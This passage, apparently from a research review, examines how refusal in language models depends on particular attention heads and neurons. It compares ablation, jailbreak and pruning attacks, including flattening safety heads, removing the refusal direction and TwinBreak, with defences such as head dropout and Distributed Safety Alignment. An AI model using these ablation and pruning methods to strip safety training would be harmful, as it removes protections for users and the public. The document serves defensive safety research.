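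Training against chosen inputs can even make a network worse at surviving damage. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using deliberately altered images for some of the networks. Those networks correctly classified about 91% of images altered by a strong attack. But when the researchers set random weights to zero, the same networks' accuracy on normal images began to fall earlier than that of ordinary networks. With 40% of the weights zeroed, it averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu and Pillai, 2019) also reported that adversarial robustness lowered fault tolerance, which makes the direction more believable. Losing random weights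 differs from losing chosen heads, but the result is a good reason not to treat the ablation curve as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, or resistance to jailbreaks as a measure of how well a model survives ablation.

### Ensembles of image classifiers

Researchers have tested in earlier work on image classifiers whether having many parts can protect a system against inputs chosen by an attacker. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Defenders combine several classifiers or detectors into an ensemble, hoping that no small alteration will make enough of them fail to defeat the whole ensemble.

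In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. In one experiment, they combined three detectors designed by different research groups and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. As with the pumps, one working detector is enough. The attacker knew how all three worked and searched for images that would get past them all at once.

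The search succeeded. The average alteration it needed, on a standard measure of distance between images, rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still imperceptible. The detectors also shared weaknesses, since images that He and colleagues built to fool one detector fooled each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time. A second ensemble, made of classifiers that specialised in different sets of digits, raised the required alteration by 81%. Combining defences therefore made attacks harder, but not by enough to stop them. The experiments used samples of only about 100 images, so the percentages are rough.

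Those detectors were not designed to complement one another. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three networks together to make different mistakes. They rewarded the networks for agreeing on the right answer but disagreeing about which wrong answers were most plausible, so that an altered image that pushed one network towards a particular mistake would be less likely to push the others the same way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, images built to fool one network fooled the others less often. Under a standard attack on the whole ensemble, accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for three networks trained without the reward.

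This improvement disappeared under stronger attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that a longer and better-tuned version of the same attack cut accuracy from 48% to 10%. Repeating that attack and adding a different kind reduced it to zero. Pang and colleagues had apparently stopped their attacks before the attacks reached full strength.

Two other ensembles did little better in the same evaluation, which concluded that "Ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak". One was based on error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that it can be recovered if some are corrupted. Each network learned a different yes-or-no question about the image, so that the right answers could correct a few wrong ones. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57%, but a better attack reduced it to less than 5%. The other ensemble took a majority vote among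 three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. The attacker averaged the three outputs and searched for images that fooled the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

A more recent defence is closer to spreading refusal over heads, because its parts belong to a single network. The network takes in each image at several resolutions and combines several of its own predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a standard set of attacks succeeded on at most 52% of images from a harder collection with 100 categories, while an attack designed for this defence succeeded on more than 85%. Stanislav Fort, who co-invented the defence, found a bug in the first version of that attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) maintains that the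 remaining robustness is "non-trivial" and that many of the successful alterations would mislead people too.

Later work has clarified when diversity helps. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers limited how sharply each ensemble member's output could change with its input. Each member became harder to fool, but the members also became more alike, so attacks on one worked more often on the others. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, ensembles under attack averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87, below some of the single models. *CEAR* (2026) combines diverse members with certification, which calculates a margin within which changes to the input can't change the answer, and reports larger margins than earlier ensembles. A certificate is much better evidence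 than a failed attack because even a cleverer attacker can't overturn it within its margin, but a jailbreak can reword a request completely, so it is hard to confine to a small margin.

The attack rates can't be carried over to language models. Most of these attackers had full access to the network and could adjust each pixel slightly, while someone typing a prompt often has neither advantage. In another way, resisting attack was easier for the ensembles, because most of their members were whole networks that computed their answers separately, while heads share a residual stream and a training process. If one image can fool separate networks with different designs, it would be surprising if heads resisted a single prompt merely because there were many of them.

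*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of shared weakness by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models, then dividing by the size of the group. If one attack breaks all ten models in a group, the score is 0.1, and if every model needs its own attack, the score is 1. Groups of digit classifiers with different architectures and training scored higher than groups that differed only in their random starting point. When 20 varied classifiers then trained on labels from one shared teacher, fewer attacks were enough to break 85% of them, although each was about as hard to fool on its own as before. Scores dropped similarly for groups of language models trained on the same stronger models' outputs. The scores are estimates and can be too high, because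 a search may miss the attack that breaks the most models.

An attacker can use a different input for each model in a group, but has to defeat enough of a single model's heads with the same prompt. The largest share of the refusal signal that any one prompt can remove is therefore a more useful measure than the number of heads. In the example with a signal of 100, refusal is safe only if that share never exceeds 60%, whether the signal comes from 8 heads or 200.

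## How concentrated is refusal in a few heads?

Researchers usually measure how much each head contributes to refusal by scoring every head and then ablating the ones that score highest. Zhou and colleagues score a head by how much the model's output changes without it, while Huang and colleagues score it by how much it writes along the refusal direction. Both groups conclude that refusal depends on a small share of heads, but they find those heads in different layers. Results from newer models are more mixed.

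### Scoring a head by what changes without it

Zhou and colleagues call their measure the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. For a harmful request q, they run the model once as normal and once with head h ablated. They then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token t:

Ships(q, h) = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t) / p_h(t)]

Here p is the intact model's distribution and p_h is the distribution without head h. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the ablation changes nothing and grows as the distributions differ more. Suppose the intact model starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and anything else with probability 0.02. A head scores about 0.002 if ablating it changes these probabilities to 0.97 and 0.03, and about 0.6 if ablating it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5.

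The score doesn't show which way the output moved, so a head whose ablation produces gibberish can score as high as one whose ablation produces compliance. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that a change from them is probably a move towards compliance. They also had the ablated models write full answers, which is a better test.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, flattening the attention of the highest-scoring head for each request modifies about 0.006% of the model's parameters. This raised the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on the same base model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

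In those figures, the head can differ from one request to the next. To find heads that matter for a whole set of requests, Zhou and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the top layer for every request and extracted the main directions in which the vectors vary. They repeated this with a head ablated and added up the angles between the old and new directions. A large total means the ablation has changed how the model represents harmful requests in general. They also ablated each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and measured attack success. Ablating most heads barely changed it, and ablating head 26 in layer 2 changed it the most.

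Zhou and colleagues' Sahara algorithm extends the search to sets of heads. It starts with an empty set, tries adding each remaining head in turn, keeps the one that gives the largest total angle, and repeats. Sets of about three heads did the most damage. With larger sets, the attack success rate fell because the models began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failed attack.

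A search like this is poor at finding redundant heads. If either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, ablating just one changes nothing, so both score near zero and Sahara is unlikely to pick either. A low Ships score shows that the model can refuse without that head, but the head may still contribute to refusal. Zhou and colleagues suspect that redundancy has made some safety heads look unimportant.

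### A misdirected head can be worse than a missing one

The rise to 0.64 came from flattening heads. The table compares flattening with shrinking a head's output almost to nothing. It gives the percentage-point change in Llama-2-7B-chat's attack success rate on two of the request sets (MaliciousInstruct first, then JailbreakBench).

| How they chose the heads | Number of heads | Flattened attention | Shrunken output |
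|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole set | 1 | +63 / +58 | +1 / −1 |
| For the whole set | 3 | +72 / +68 | +2 / −1 |
| For the whole set | 5 | +66 / +63 | +3 / 0 |
| For each request | 1 | +66 / +62 | +7 / +3 |
| For each request | 3 | +33 / +39 | +32 / +41 |
| For each request | 5 | +56 / +52 | +28 / +44 |

When heads were chosen for the whole set, shrinking up to five of them barely affected refusal, but flattening a single head broke it on most requests. One likely reason is that later layers still use the uninformative average that a flattened head writes. If the head is in layer 2, nearly thirty layers can build on the error. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's terms, Llama-2-7B-chat seems to tolerate "Byzantine" heads much less well than heads that output nothing.

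Whether a head counts as a safety head depends partly on how the researcher disables it. When Zhou and colleagues chose three heads separately for each request, shrinking them did about as much damage as flattening them. In Vicuna, with heads chosen for the whole set of requests, shrinking did slightly more damage than flattening on MaliciousInstruct (13 points versus 11, averaged over one to five heads) and much less on JailbreakBench (8 versus 33). The two methods also ranked heads differently, with little overlap between their top ten heads in Llama-2-7B-chat.

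Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found a similar contrast in newer models. In Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing up to 20 heads removed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. Redirecting attention in the layers that held many of those heads, however, broke many refusals in Mistral and Llama. But they had chosen heads that pay a lot of attention to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), without checking that those heads affect refusal. Zeroing 20 random heads had no effect either, so the first result may show only that they zeroed heads that aren't needed for refusal.

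Zhou and colleagues also replaced all of a chat model's attention parameters with those of its base model, which had no safety training. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model. Safety training must therefore have made most of its difference outside the attention heads, probably in the feed-forward blocks. This fits their view that safety heads mainly extract information about the request, which the base model had already learned to do.

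If that is right, the rise from 0.04 to 0.64 is weak evidence that the model's ability to refuse is located in one head, and better evidence that one head can pass misleading information to the parts that produce refusals. A model could lose many heads and still refuse, yet fail to refuse when a prompt makes one early head attend to the wrong words.

### Scoring a head by what it writes

Huang and colleagues measure a head's own output instead. They take what the head writes at the last token of the request, O_h, and compute the size of its projection on the refusal direction r:

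s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

Without the absolute value, this is r̂ᵀO_h, which measures how much a head pushes towards refusal. They scored every head on 50 harmful requests, ranked the heads separately for each request, zeroed the top n and had Llama-Guard-3-8B judge the answers.

In all four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B), harmful answers became much more common after Huang and colleagues ablated a moderate number of heads. The harmful answers they quote came after 20 ablations in Qwen, 40 in Llama-2 and Qwen2, and 50 in Llama-3. Fifty heads are only about 5% of Llama-3's total, but far more than the single head that Zhou and colleagues flattened. Huang and colleagues stopped at 200 heads, where answers became very short or incoherent. That is about a fifth of the heads in three of the models and about a quarter of the 784 in Qwen2.

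Qwen's answers became confused earlier. It apologised and said it wasn't sure what the user meant in none of its replies with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A judge that checks for unsafe content counts such replies as harmless, so a flat or falling rate of unsafe replies at this stage doesn't mean the model has started to refuse again. Huang and colleagues make the same point.

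The top heads were similar across requests. In Llama-2, heads 0 and 1 in layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 in layer 16 ranked near the top for all 50 requests. This overlap makes refusal look more fragile, since an attack that weakens those few heads might work on many requests. Huang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks lowered the combined score of the top eight heads.

Scoring heads by absolute value doesn't distinguish those that push for refusal from those that push against it. Suppose three heads write +3, −3 and +1 along the refusal direction, for a total of 1. The first two tie for the top score. Zeroing both leaves the total at 1, but zeroing only the first cuts it to −2. If the top-ranked heads include some that oppose refusal, the curves overstate how many heads an attacker would need to remove.

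At least some models have heads that suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for them in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Ablating 3% of the heads it identified cut the probability of harmful output to below 10%. An unsigned score would list these heads with those that support refusal.

The formula also leaves out what a head does on harmless requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign and subtracts the head's projection on a closely matched harmless request. If head A writes 3 on both kinds of request, while head B writes 2 on harmful ones and 0 on harmless ones, Huang and colleagues would rank A first and Son and colleagues would rank B first. Zeroing A removes more of the refusal signal, but only B helps the model tell the two kinds of request apart.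 Heads like A would also rank near the top for every request, which could account for some of the consistency that Huang and colleagues observed.

With this stricter score, Son and colleagues still found that most heads contributed little and a small subset stood out. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B that they had fine-tuned to refuse. Ablating the top five heads reduced the model's projection on a shared refusal direction more than ablating random heads did. This test measured only the projection, so it doesn't show how many refusals those five heads support.

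### Early heads or late heads

Zhou and colleagues' most important head is in layer 2 of 32, and Huang and colleagues say the heads that Sahara finds are mainly in early layers. The heads that Huang and colleagues found are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Both groups studied Llama-2-7B-chat, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Four studies of Llama-3-8B also found important heads at very different depths.

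| Study | What the score measures | Where the heads are in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Size of the projection on the refusal direction | Mostly middle and upper layers |
| Son and colleagues | Signed projection, minus that for a matched harmless request | Top five in about the last fifth of the layers |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | Nine of the top 20 in the first layer |
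| Yin and colleagues | Difference in response to harmful and harmless inputs | 80 heads in the first 13 layers |

The last row gives little evidence about later layers, because Yin and colleagues searched only the first 13. The other rows differ mainly because the scores measure different things.

In a hypothetical network, one head in layer 2 detects that a request mentions a weapon. It writes this along its own direction and adds nothing along the refusal direction. Ten later heads read what it wrote, and each adds 0.8 towards refusal, for a total of 8. Projection and ablation scores both describe this network correctly, but they rank its heads in opposite orders. Projection gives the early head 0 and each late head 0.8. In ablation, removing the early head lowers the total from 8 to 0, while removing one late head lowers it only to 7.2.

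The late heads in this network all depend on one early head, so adding more late heads wouldn't help if the early one failed. Ranking heads by projection would never identify the early head.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found something similar in Qwen3-8B, using prompts on topics that Chinese models often censor. Frank first ranked all 1,152 heads by how directly they pushed the next word towards a refusal. A head in layer 35 ranked first, and one in layer 17 ranked 292nd in the larger set of prompts. Frank then took ten candidate heads and swapped each one's output between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one. In this test, the layer 17 head had the strongest combined effect, and ablating it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. The swaps moved Frank's measure by only about 1%, so this head is far from controlling refusal on its own. Layer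 17 is about halfway up the network, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't confirm that the key heads are in the earliest layers.

Two other choices probably widened the gap. Flattening favours early heads, since an error in layer 2 can affect more later layers than an error in layer 20. Projection may favour later heads, because Huang and colleagues use a refusal direction from a single layer for all heads, and an early head's output may not yet lie along that direction.

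### Templates, judges and newer models

Zhou and colleagues' main result also depends on how they presented the requests. They used a bare template that labels the query and the answer, with no system prompt. With Llama-2's official format and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and flattening the safety head raised the attack success rate to just over 0.3. This is still a serious failure, but it is only about half the 0.64 they found with the bare template.

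Their judge searched for refusal phrases and did not assess whether an answer was harmful. The list included ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so a harmful answer with a mild warning could count as a refusal. An irrelevant answer without any of the listed words could count as a successful attack, though they removed some of these errors by screening out repetitive and very short answers. Nguyen and colleagues' translation attacks showed that searching for refusal phrases can greatly overstate success, so comparing the 0.64 with Huang and colleagues' curves, which use a different judge, would be risky.

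Frank ablated attention heads in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and had human raters label 33 answers to harmful requests under each condition. The raters did not know which heads Frank had ablated.

| Heads ablated | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One in layer 13 | 32 |
| Five in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten across several layers | 8 |
| A different set of 26 across several layers | 14 |

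Removing one head, or several in the same layer, had little effect on refusal in Phi-4-mini, but removing ten well-chosen heads in different layers did much more damage. The model therefore has some redundancy without special training, although ten heads is still a small number. The choice of heads matters more than the number, since removing the set of 26 did less damage than removing the set of ten. The raters recorded only whether the model refused, so some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been useless rather than harmful. In a similar test on groups of heads in Gemma-2-2B, automatically scored refusals fell only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

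Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, found more compact sets by a different method. They used gradient descent to train on-off switches that identify parts whose removal stops the model from refusing but preserves its other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 31 heads (3.03%) and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%. When they searched only among heads, removing 91 (8.89%) raised the rate to just 60.2%, with a larger loss on a test of general knowledge. When they searched only among neurons, removing 0.32% was enough to reach 96.1%.

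Refusal in this model seems to depend on a small share of its parts, but that share is not well described as a set of whole attention heads. Yu and colleagues count single units inside attention as neurons, so their result doesn't prove that refusal depends only on feed-forward blocks. It does suggest that a model with refusal spread over many heads could still have a weak point elsewhere.

Small models can also lack an obvious single head whose removal stops refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused after ablation of any single head or any one layer's attention. Broader ablation made the model produce garbage in reply to both harmful and harmless requests, so it gave no evidence of a separate set of refusal heads.

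The concentration may also change with scale. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model. This could mean that refusal is spread more evenly across heads in larger models. But larger models usually have more heads, so each head could matter less even if the same percentage of them accounted for most of the refusal.

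## What does training with parts switched off achieve?

If refusal depends on a few heads, one remedy is to train the model to refuse with those heads switched off. The technique comes from dropout, a standard training method that switches off some of a network's units at random at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Huang and colleagues apply it to whole attention heads. In 2026 several other groups tried related methods on the neurons in feed-forward blocks, with stricter tests and better controls.

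### How attention-head dropout works

Developers rarely publish their safety-training data, so Huang and colleagues could not train their four models from scratch. They started from the finished chat models and built a small training set from the models' own answers. Each model replied to 256 harmful instructions, presumably refusing most of them, and to harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. None of the 256 harmful instructions appears in the safety tests.

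During training on a harmful instruction, every head in every layer has a probability β of being off. Let M_h be 0 if head h is off and 1 if it is on. The method replaces the head's output O_h with

Õ_h = M_h × O_h / (1 − β)

Huang and colleagues set β, the probability that a head is switched off, to 0.5. They double the output of the remaining heads to keep the layer's expected output the same. In Llama-3-8B, about 512 of the 1,024 heads stay on at each step. The same heads are off for every token and every example in the batch, so they contribute nothing to either the request or the reply. For harmless instructions, β is 0, so every head stays on. After training, all the heads work normally.

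The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

Loss = 0.2 × L_harmful + 0.8 × L_harmless

Each loss is the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to its recorded reply y after instruction x. The loss on harmful instructions trains the model to give its usual refusal with half its heads missing, while the loss on harmless ones preserves its other behaviour. Huang and colleagues made ten passes through the data. They mention that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could cause overfitting and a notable loss of general ability, but they give no figures for those rates.

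There is a simple reason to expect this training to spread refusal out. Let c_h be the amount that head h adds along the refusal direction. The masks leave the expected total unchanged but make it vary from step to step. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, work out the variance for the equivalent method on neurons:

Var(total) = β/(1 − β) × Σ c_h²

Training rewards spreading the refusal signal evenly, because the sum of squares for a fixed total is smallest when every head contributes equally. In the hypothetical model with 200 heads, the normal refusal signal is 100 and the threshold is 40. If two heads supply 40 each and the other 198 share the remaining 20, the masks remove both leading heads on a quarter of training steps. The signal then falls to about 20, the model fails to refuse, and the loss is high. If all 200 heads supply 0.5 each, the signal has a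 standard deviation of only 7 and practically never falls below 40.

### What changed in the four models

After training, Huang and colleagues computed a new refusal direction for each model, ranked its heads again and repeated their ablation test. As they zeroed more heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly than before. Because they ranked the heads afresh, this result doesn't merely show that a different small set of heads now matters most.

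The flatter curves could still have causes other than refusal spreading across more heads. Training and testing both replace a head's output with zeros. Li and Janson's work on GPT-2-small suggests that zeros do much of their damage by disrupting later components, and a model trained with half its heads zeroed may have adapted to this. Refusal may also have moved out of the heads. The dropout never touches the feed-forward blocks, so training could make those blocks respond more strongly to whatever signal gets through. Ablating the retrained models' heads by flattening or resampling, and then ablating their neurons, would help separate these explanations.

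Huang and colleagues also tried four automated jailbreaks. Two evolve whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, one searches for a string to attach to the request, and one uses random search guided by the model's output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 38 → 0.67 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.67 |
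| Hierarchical genetic search | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| String search | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Random search | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

These reductions are very large. The averages and their spreads are consistent with three runs on 50 requests. If so, the true rate could be as high as about 6% where the recorded rate is zero, which is still far below the starting rate of 100%.

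The models kept most of their general ability. Across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, no model's score fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. Over-refusal on the hard *OR-Bench* subset rose from 79.08% to 81.05% in Llama-2 and fell in the other three models, by 2.4 points in Llama-3, 1.2 in Qwen2 and less than 0.1 in Qwen, so the added robustness didn't come from a general increase in refusals. Qwen2, which was still the weakest against jailbreaks, also refuses by far the fewest harmless requests (13.26% after training). With only four models this may be a coincidence, but a model's overall strictness could matter as well as how widely it spreads refusal.

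### The missing control

Huang and colleagues conclude that models resist jailbreaks better because refusal is spread over more heads. They compare each original model with the same model after ten passes of extra safety training with dropout. Either the extra training or the dropout could have produced the improvement. Separating their effects would require a third version, trained on the same instructions and with the same weights on the two losses, but with β set to 0. Neither the main paper nor its appendix includes one.

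It is hard to guess how that version would do. The training targets are replies the model already gives, so without masks there may be little to learn, and the control might barely differ from the original. But repeating a refusal ten times should make the model more likely to give it, and several of these attacks search for wordings that make a refusal less likely to begin.

A training set of this size can lower attack success without any dropout. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compiled the 256 harmful instructions that Huang and colleagues later borrowed. They used the same instructions with Alpaca and the same weight of 0.2, but left every head on. For half of the harmful training examples, they began the reply with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and trained the model to break off and refuse. In Llama-2-7B, the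 success rate of a string-search attack on a standard set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The success rate of an attack that only varies how the model samples its words fell from 84.3% to 1.0%. Head dropout doesn't use these recovery examples, so this experiment isn't the missing control. But it shows that retraining an already safe model on 256 instructions can make it much harder to jailbreak for reasons unrelated to how many heads take part.

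In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran the right kind of control for a similar method on neurons. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and used its weights to pick the 5% of neurons that most indicated harm. They trained the model to refuse both with those neurons active and with them switched off (masked), penalised any difference between the two outputs, and picked the neurons again every 200 steps. The control kept the refusal training but removed the masking. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the first row is the average over five jailbreak methods.

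| Attack | No defence | Refusal training only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Pruning of safety neurons | 89% | 71% | 4% |

Refusal training alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement against jailbreaks, but only about a fifth of the improvement against pruning. Masking seems to help most against the kind of damage it imitates. If heads behave like neurons, much of the fall in Huang and colleagues' jailbreak rates would have happened without dropout, but dropout would account for a larger share of the change in their ablation curves.

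Masking alone also didn't help in this study. When Gao and colleagues kept the masks but dropped the penalty for differing outputs, pruning attacks succeeded 78% of the time and jailbreaks 11%, both slightly more often than with refusal training only. They report accuracy on four ordinary tasks but not how often the model refuses harmless requests, so some of the near-zero attack success rates could reflect a model that refuses too much.

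### Were the jailbreaks strong enough?

An attack string tuned to one set of weights may stop working after almost any retraining, so if Huang and colleagues had only replayed prompts that worked on the original models, their results would be weak evidence of robustness. They report in their appendix that they ran each attack from its official code. That code builds prompts for whichever model it is given, so they probably searched for new prompts against the retrained models, but they never say so.

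The genetic and string searches may also have missed attacks that would have worked. During these searches, the attack code kept its original method of judging success by matching text in the answer, and Llama-Guard-3-8B graded the answers only at the end. If a search stopped as soon as it found an answer with no refusal phrase, a vague or evasive answer could have ended it early and been graded as a failed attack, when a longer search might have succeeded. Using Llama-Guard to judge answers during the search would remove this doubt.

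The attacks were also general-purpose. The first attack on Pang and colleagues' image classifiers was too, and it made the classifiers look far more robust than they were. A test tailored to head dropout would search for prompts that lower the combined refusal signal from all the heads at once. Huang and colleagues report how far jailbreaks lower the top heads' combined score, but only for the original models. Measuring this in the retrained models too would show directly whether a jailbreak removes a smaller share of the signal after training.

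### Independent masks rehearse independent failures

During training, the masks switch off each head independently of the others, but a jailbreak reaches every head through the same prompt.

With β = 0.5, a mask would switch off all 21 of the heads that Yin and colleagues saw weaken under attack about once in two million draws. Training shows the model a harmful instruction only 2,560 times (256 instructions, ten times each), and it draws fewer masks than that because examples in a batch share one. The model will therefore almost certainly never train with all 21 heads switched off together.

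Rescaling further reduces the model's practice at refusing on a weak signal, because the surviving heads write at double strength and keep the average refusal signal at its normal level. In the model with 200 equal heads, the signal is within 21 points of 100 on more than 99% of training steps. A jailbreak that cuts every contribution by 65% lowers it to 35, which is nine standard deviations below the average. The masks also change the total less as refusal becomes more evenly spread, so the model gets even less of this practice as the training succeeds.

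Dropout could still help against jailbreaks indirectly, by lowering the signal the model needs in order to refuse. Early in training, while refusal depends on a few heads, the masks often cut that signal sharply, and the model may learn to refuse anyway. In the hypothetical model, lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 would be enough to withstand the 65% cut. A lower threshold would normally make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too. Huang and colleagues found no general rise in over-refusal, but training on the harmless examples may have offset the effect. If dropout helps this way, the benefit comes from the lower threshold, and a model with eight heads could have it as easily as one with 200.

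### Distributed Safety Alignment

Distributed Safety Alignment, which Xie and colleagues published in August 2026, spreads refusal over the neurons in feed-forward blocks instead of over attention heads. A feed-forward block turns each token's vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and combines them into the vector it adds to the residual stream.

The method begins by estimating how much each neuron supports refusal. Let a be a neuron's activation and L the model's loss on a correct refusal, which is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. The derivative ∂L/∂a measures how fast the loss changes with the activation, so setting the neuron to zero should change the loss by about −a × ∂L/∂a. The score keeps only increases in the loss and averages them over tokens and requests:

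Score = average of max(0, −a × ∂L/∂a)

A neuron with a = 2 and ∂L/∂a = −0.3 scores 0.6, because removing it should raise the loss by 0.6. If the derivative were +0.3, removing the neuron should make refusal more likely, and the score would be 0. Unlike Huang and colleagues' head score, this score depends on the sign.

Xie and colleagues then switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. They also apply dropout to the remaining neurons at a rate of 0.15, independently for each neuron and token, to stop refusal from depending on another small group. They train the feed-forward blocks on both refusals and harmless answers under these conditions, then switch all the neurons back on after training.

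The main test is a pruning attack that ranks neurons by two measures of how differently they respond to harmful and harmless requests, then removes about 3,700 neurons from the top of the two rankings. The attack recomputes the rankings for each model it targets. After pruning, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, compared with 9 for the model trained with Distributed Safety Alignment.

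The pruned model still answered every harmless request in a small test, and its score on a set of science questions fell by only 1.4 points. Before pruning, it refused 4.8% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 4.0% for the original model. With 1,000 masked neurons instead of 8,000, the pruned model gave no harmful answers, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. A low attack success rate after pruning is therefore not enough to show that refusal is well distributed.

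#### Pruning again, and pruning differently

An attacker who fails once can look for the neurons that took over. Xie and colleagues simulated this by ranking the pruned model's neurons again and removing more of them. Harmful answers rose from 9 to 38 after a second round, with 7,401 neurons gone, and to 39 after a third, with 10,191 gone. In a separate test, they pruned each model until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took the removal of 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the retrained one. The second figure is almost exactly the number masked in training, so the model may tolerate losing about as many neurons as it was trained to do without, though one measurement can't establish this.

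They also tried three attacks that choose their targets in other ways. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 313, before and after Distributed Safety Alignment.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning neurons by gradients | 238 → 9 | 305 → 15 |
| Pruning by size of weights and activations | 87 → 4 | 303 → 9 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 299 → 289 | 133 → 17 |

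The results for the first two attacks suggest that the benefit isn't specific to one way of ranking neurons. These results are not completely independent evidence, because Xie and colleagues cite the same two attacks on Qwen2.5-7B among their reasons for masking 8,000 neurons.

Removing the refusal direction still overcame Qwen2.5-7B's refusal on 92% of requests. The model could lose thousands of neurons and keep refusing, but it had almost no protection against this intervention, which cancels what many neurons have in common. Llama-3.2-3B did much better, so this weakness is not inevitable. Xie and colleagues describe the theory behind their method as a local explanation that doesn't guarantee fully independent routes to refusal.

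### SafeNeuron and Mask2Shield

SafeNeuron, an earlier method by Wang, Liang and colleagues, finds the neurons linked to refusal, freezes them and trains the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. The aim is for other neurons to learn to refuse as well. The frozen neurons stay active, so the model can still use them to refuse during training.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) switches off selected neurons for the first 50 tokens of a harmful training example and trains the model to refuse using the remaining neurons. On harmless examples, all the neurons stay on, and the model learns to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself. The training set has only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless examples.

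The table compares the three methods by the number of harmful answers, out of 313, under the pruning attack that Xie and colleagues use as their main test. Xie's and Ying's teams each made their own measurements of the original models.

| Model | Original (Xie / Ying) | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 / 253 | 137 | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 / 279 | 183 | 35 | 9 |
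| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 / 270 | 56 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 / 265 | 114 | 4 | 37 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 / 210 | 23 | 30 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 273 / 273 | 69 | 1 | 3 |

Both newer methods usually beat SafeNeuron, often by a wide margin. Neither is clearly better, and the two studies report such different results for the original Gemma-7B that small differences between the last two columns mean little. Mask2Shield also makes some models less capable. For example, Gemma-7B's score on a set of maths problems fell from 33% to 26%.

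Mask2Shield also protected models against TwinBreak, a pruning attack that selects neurons by a different rule and removes 1% of its candidates in each of five rounds. On one standard set of harmful requests, TwinBreak got harmful answers from four undefended models about 96% of the time. Against versions with Mask2Shield, its success rate after the fifth round was 6% or less.

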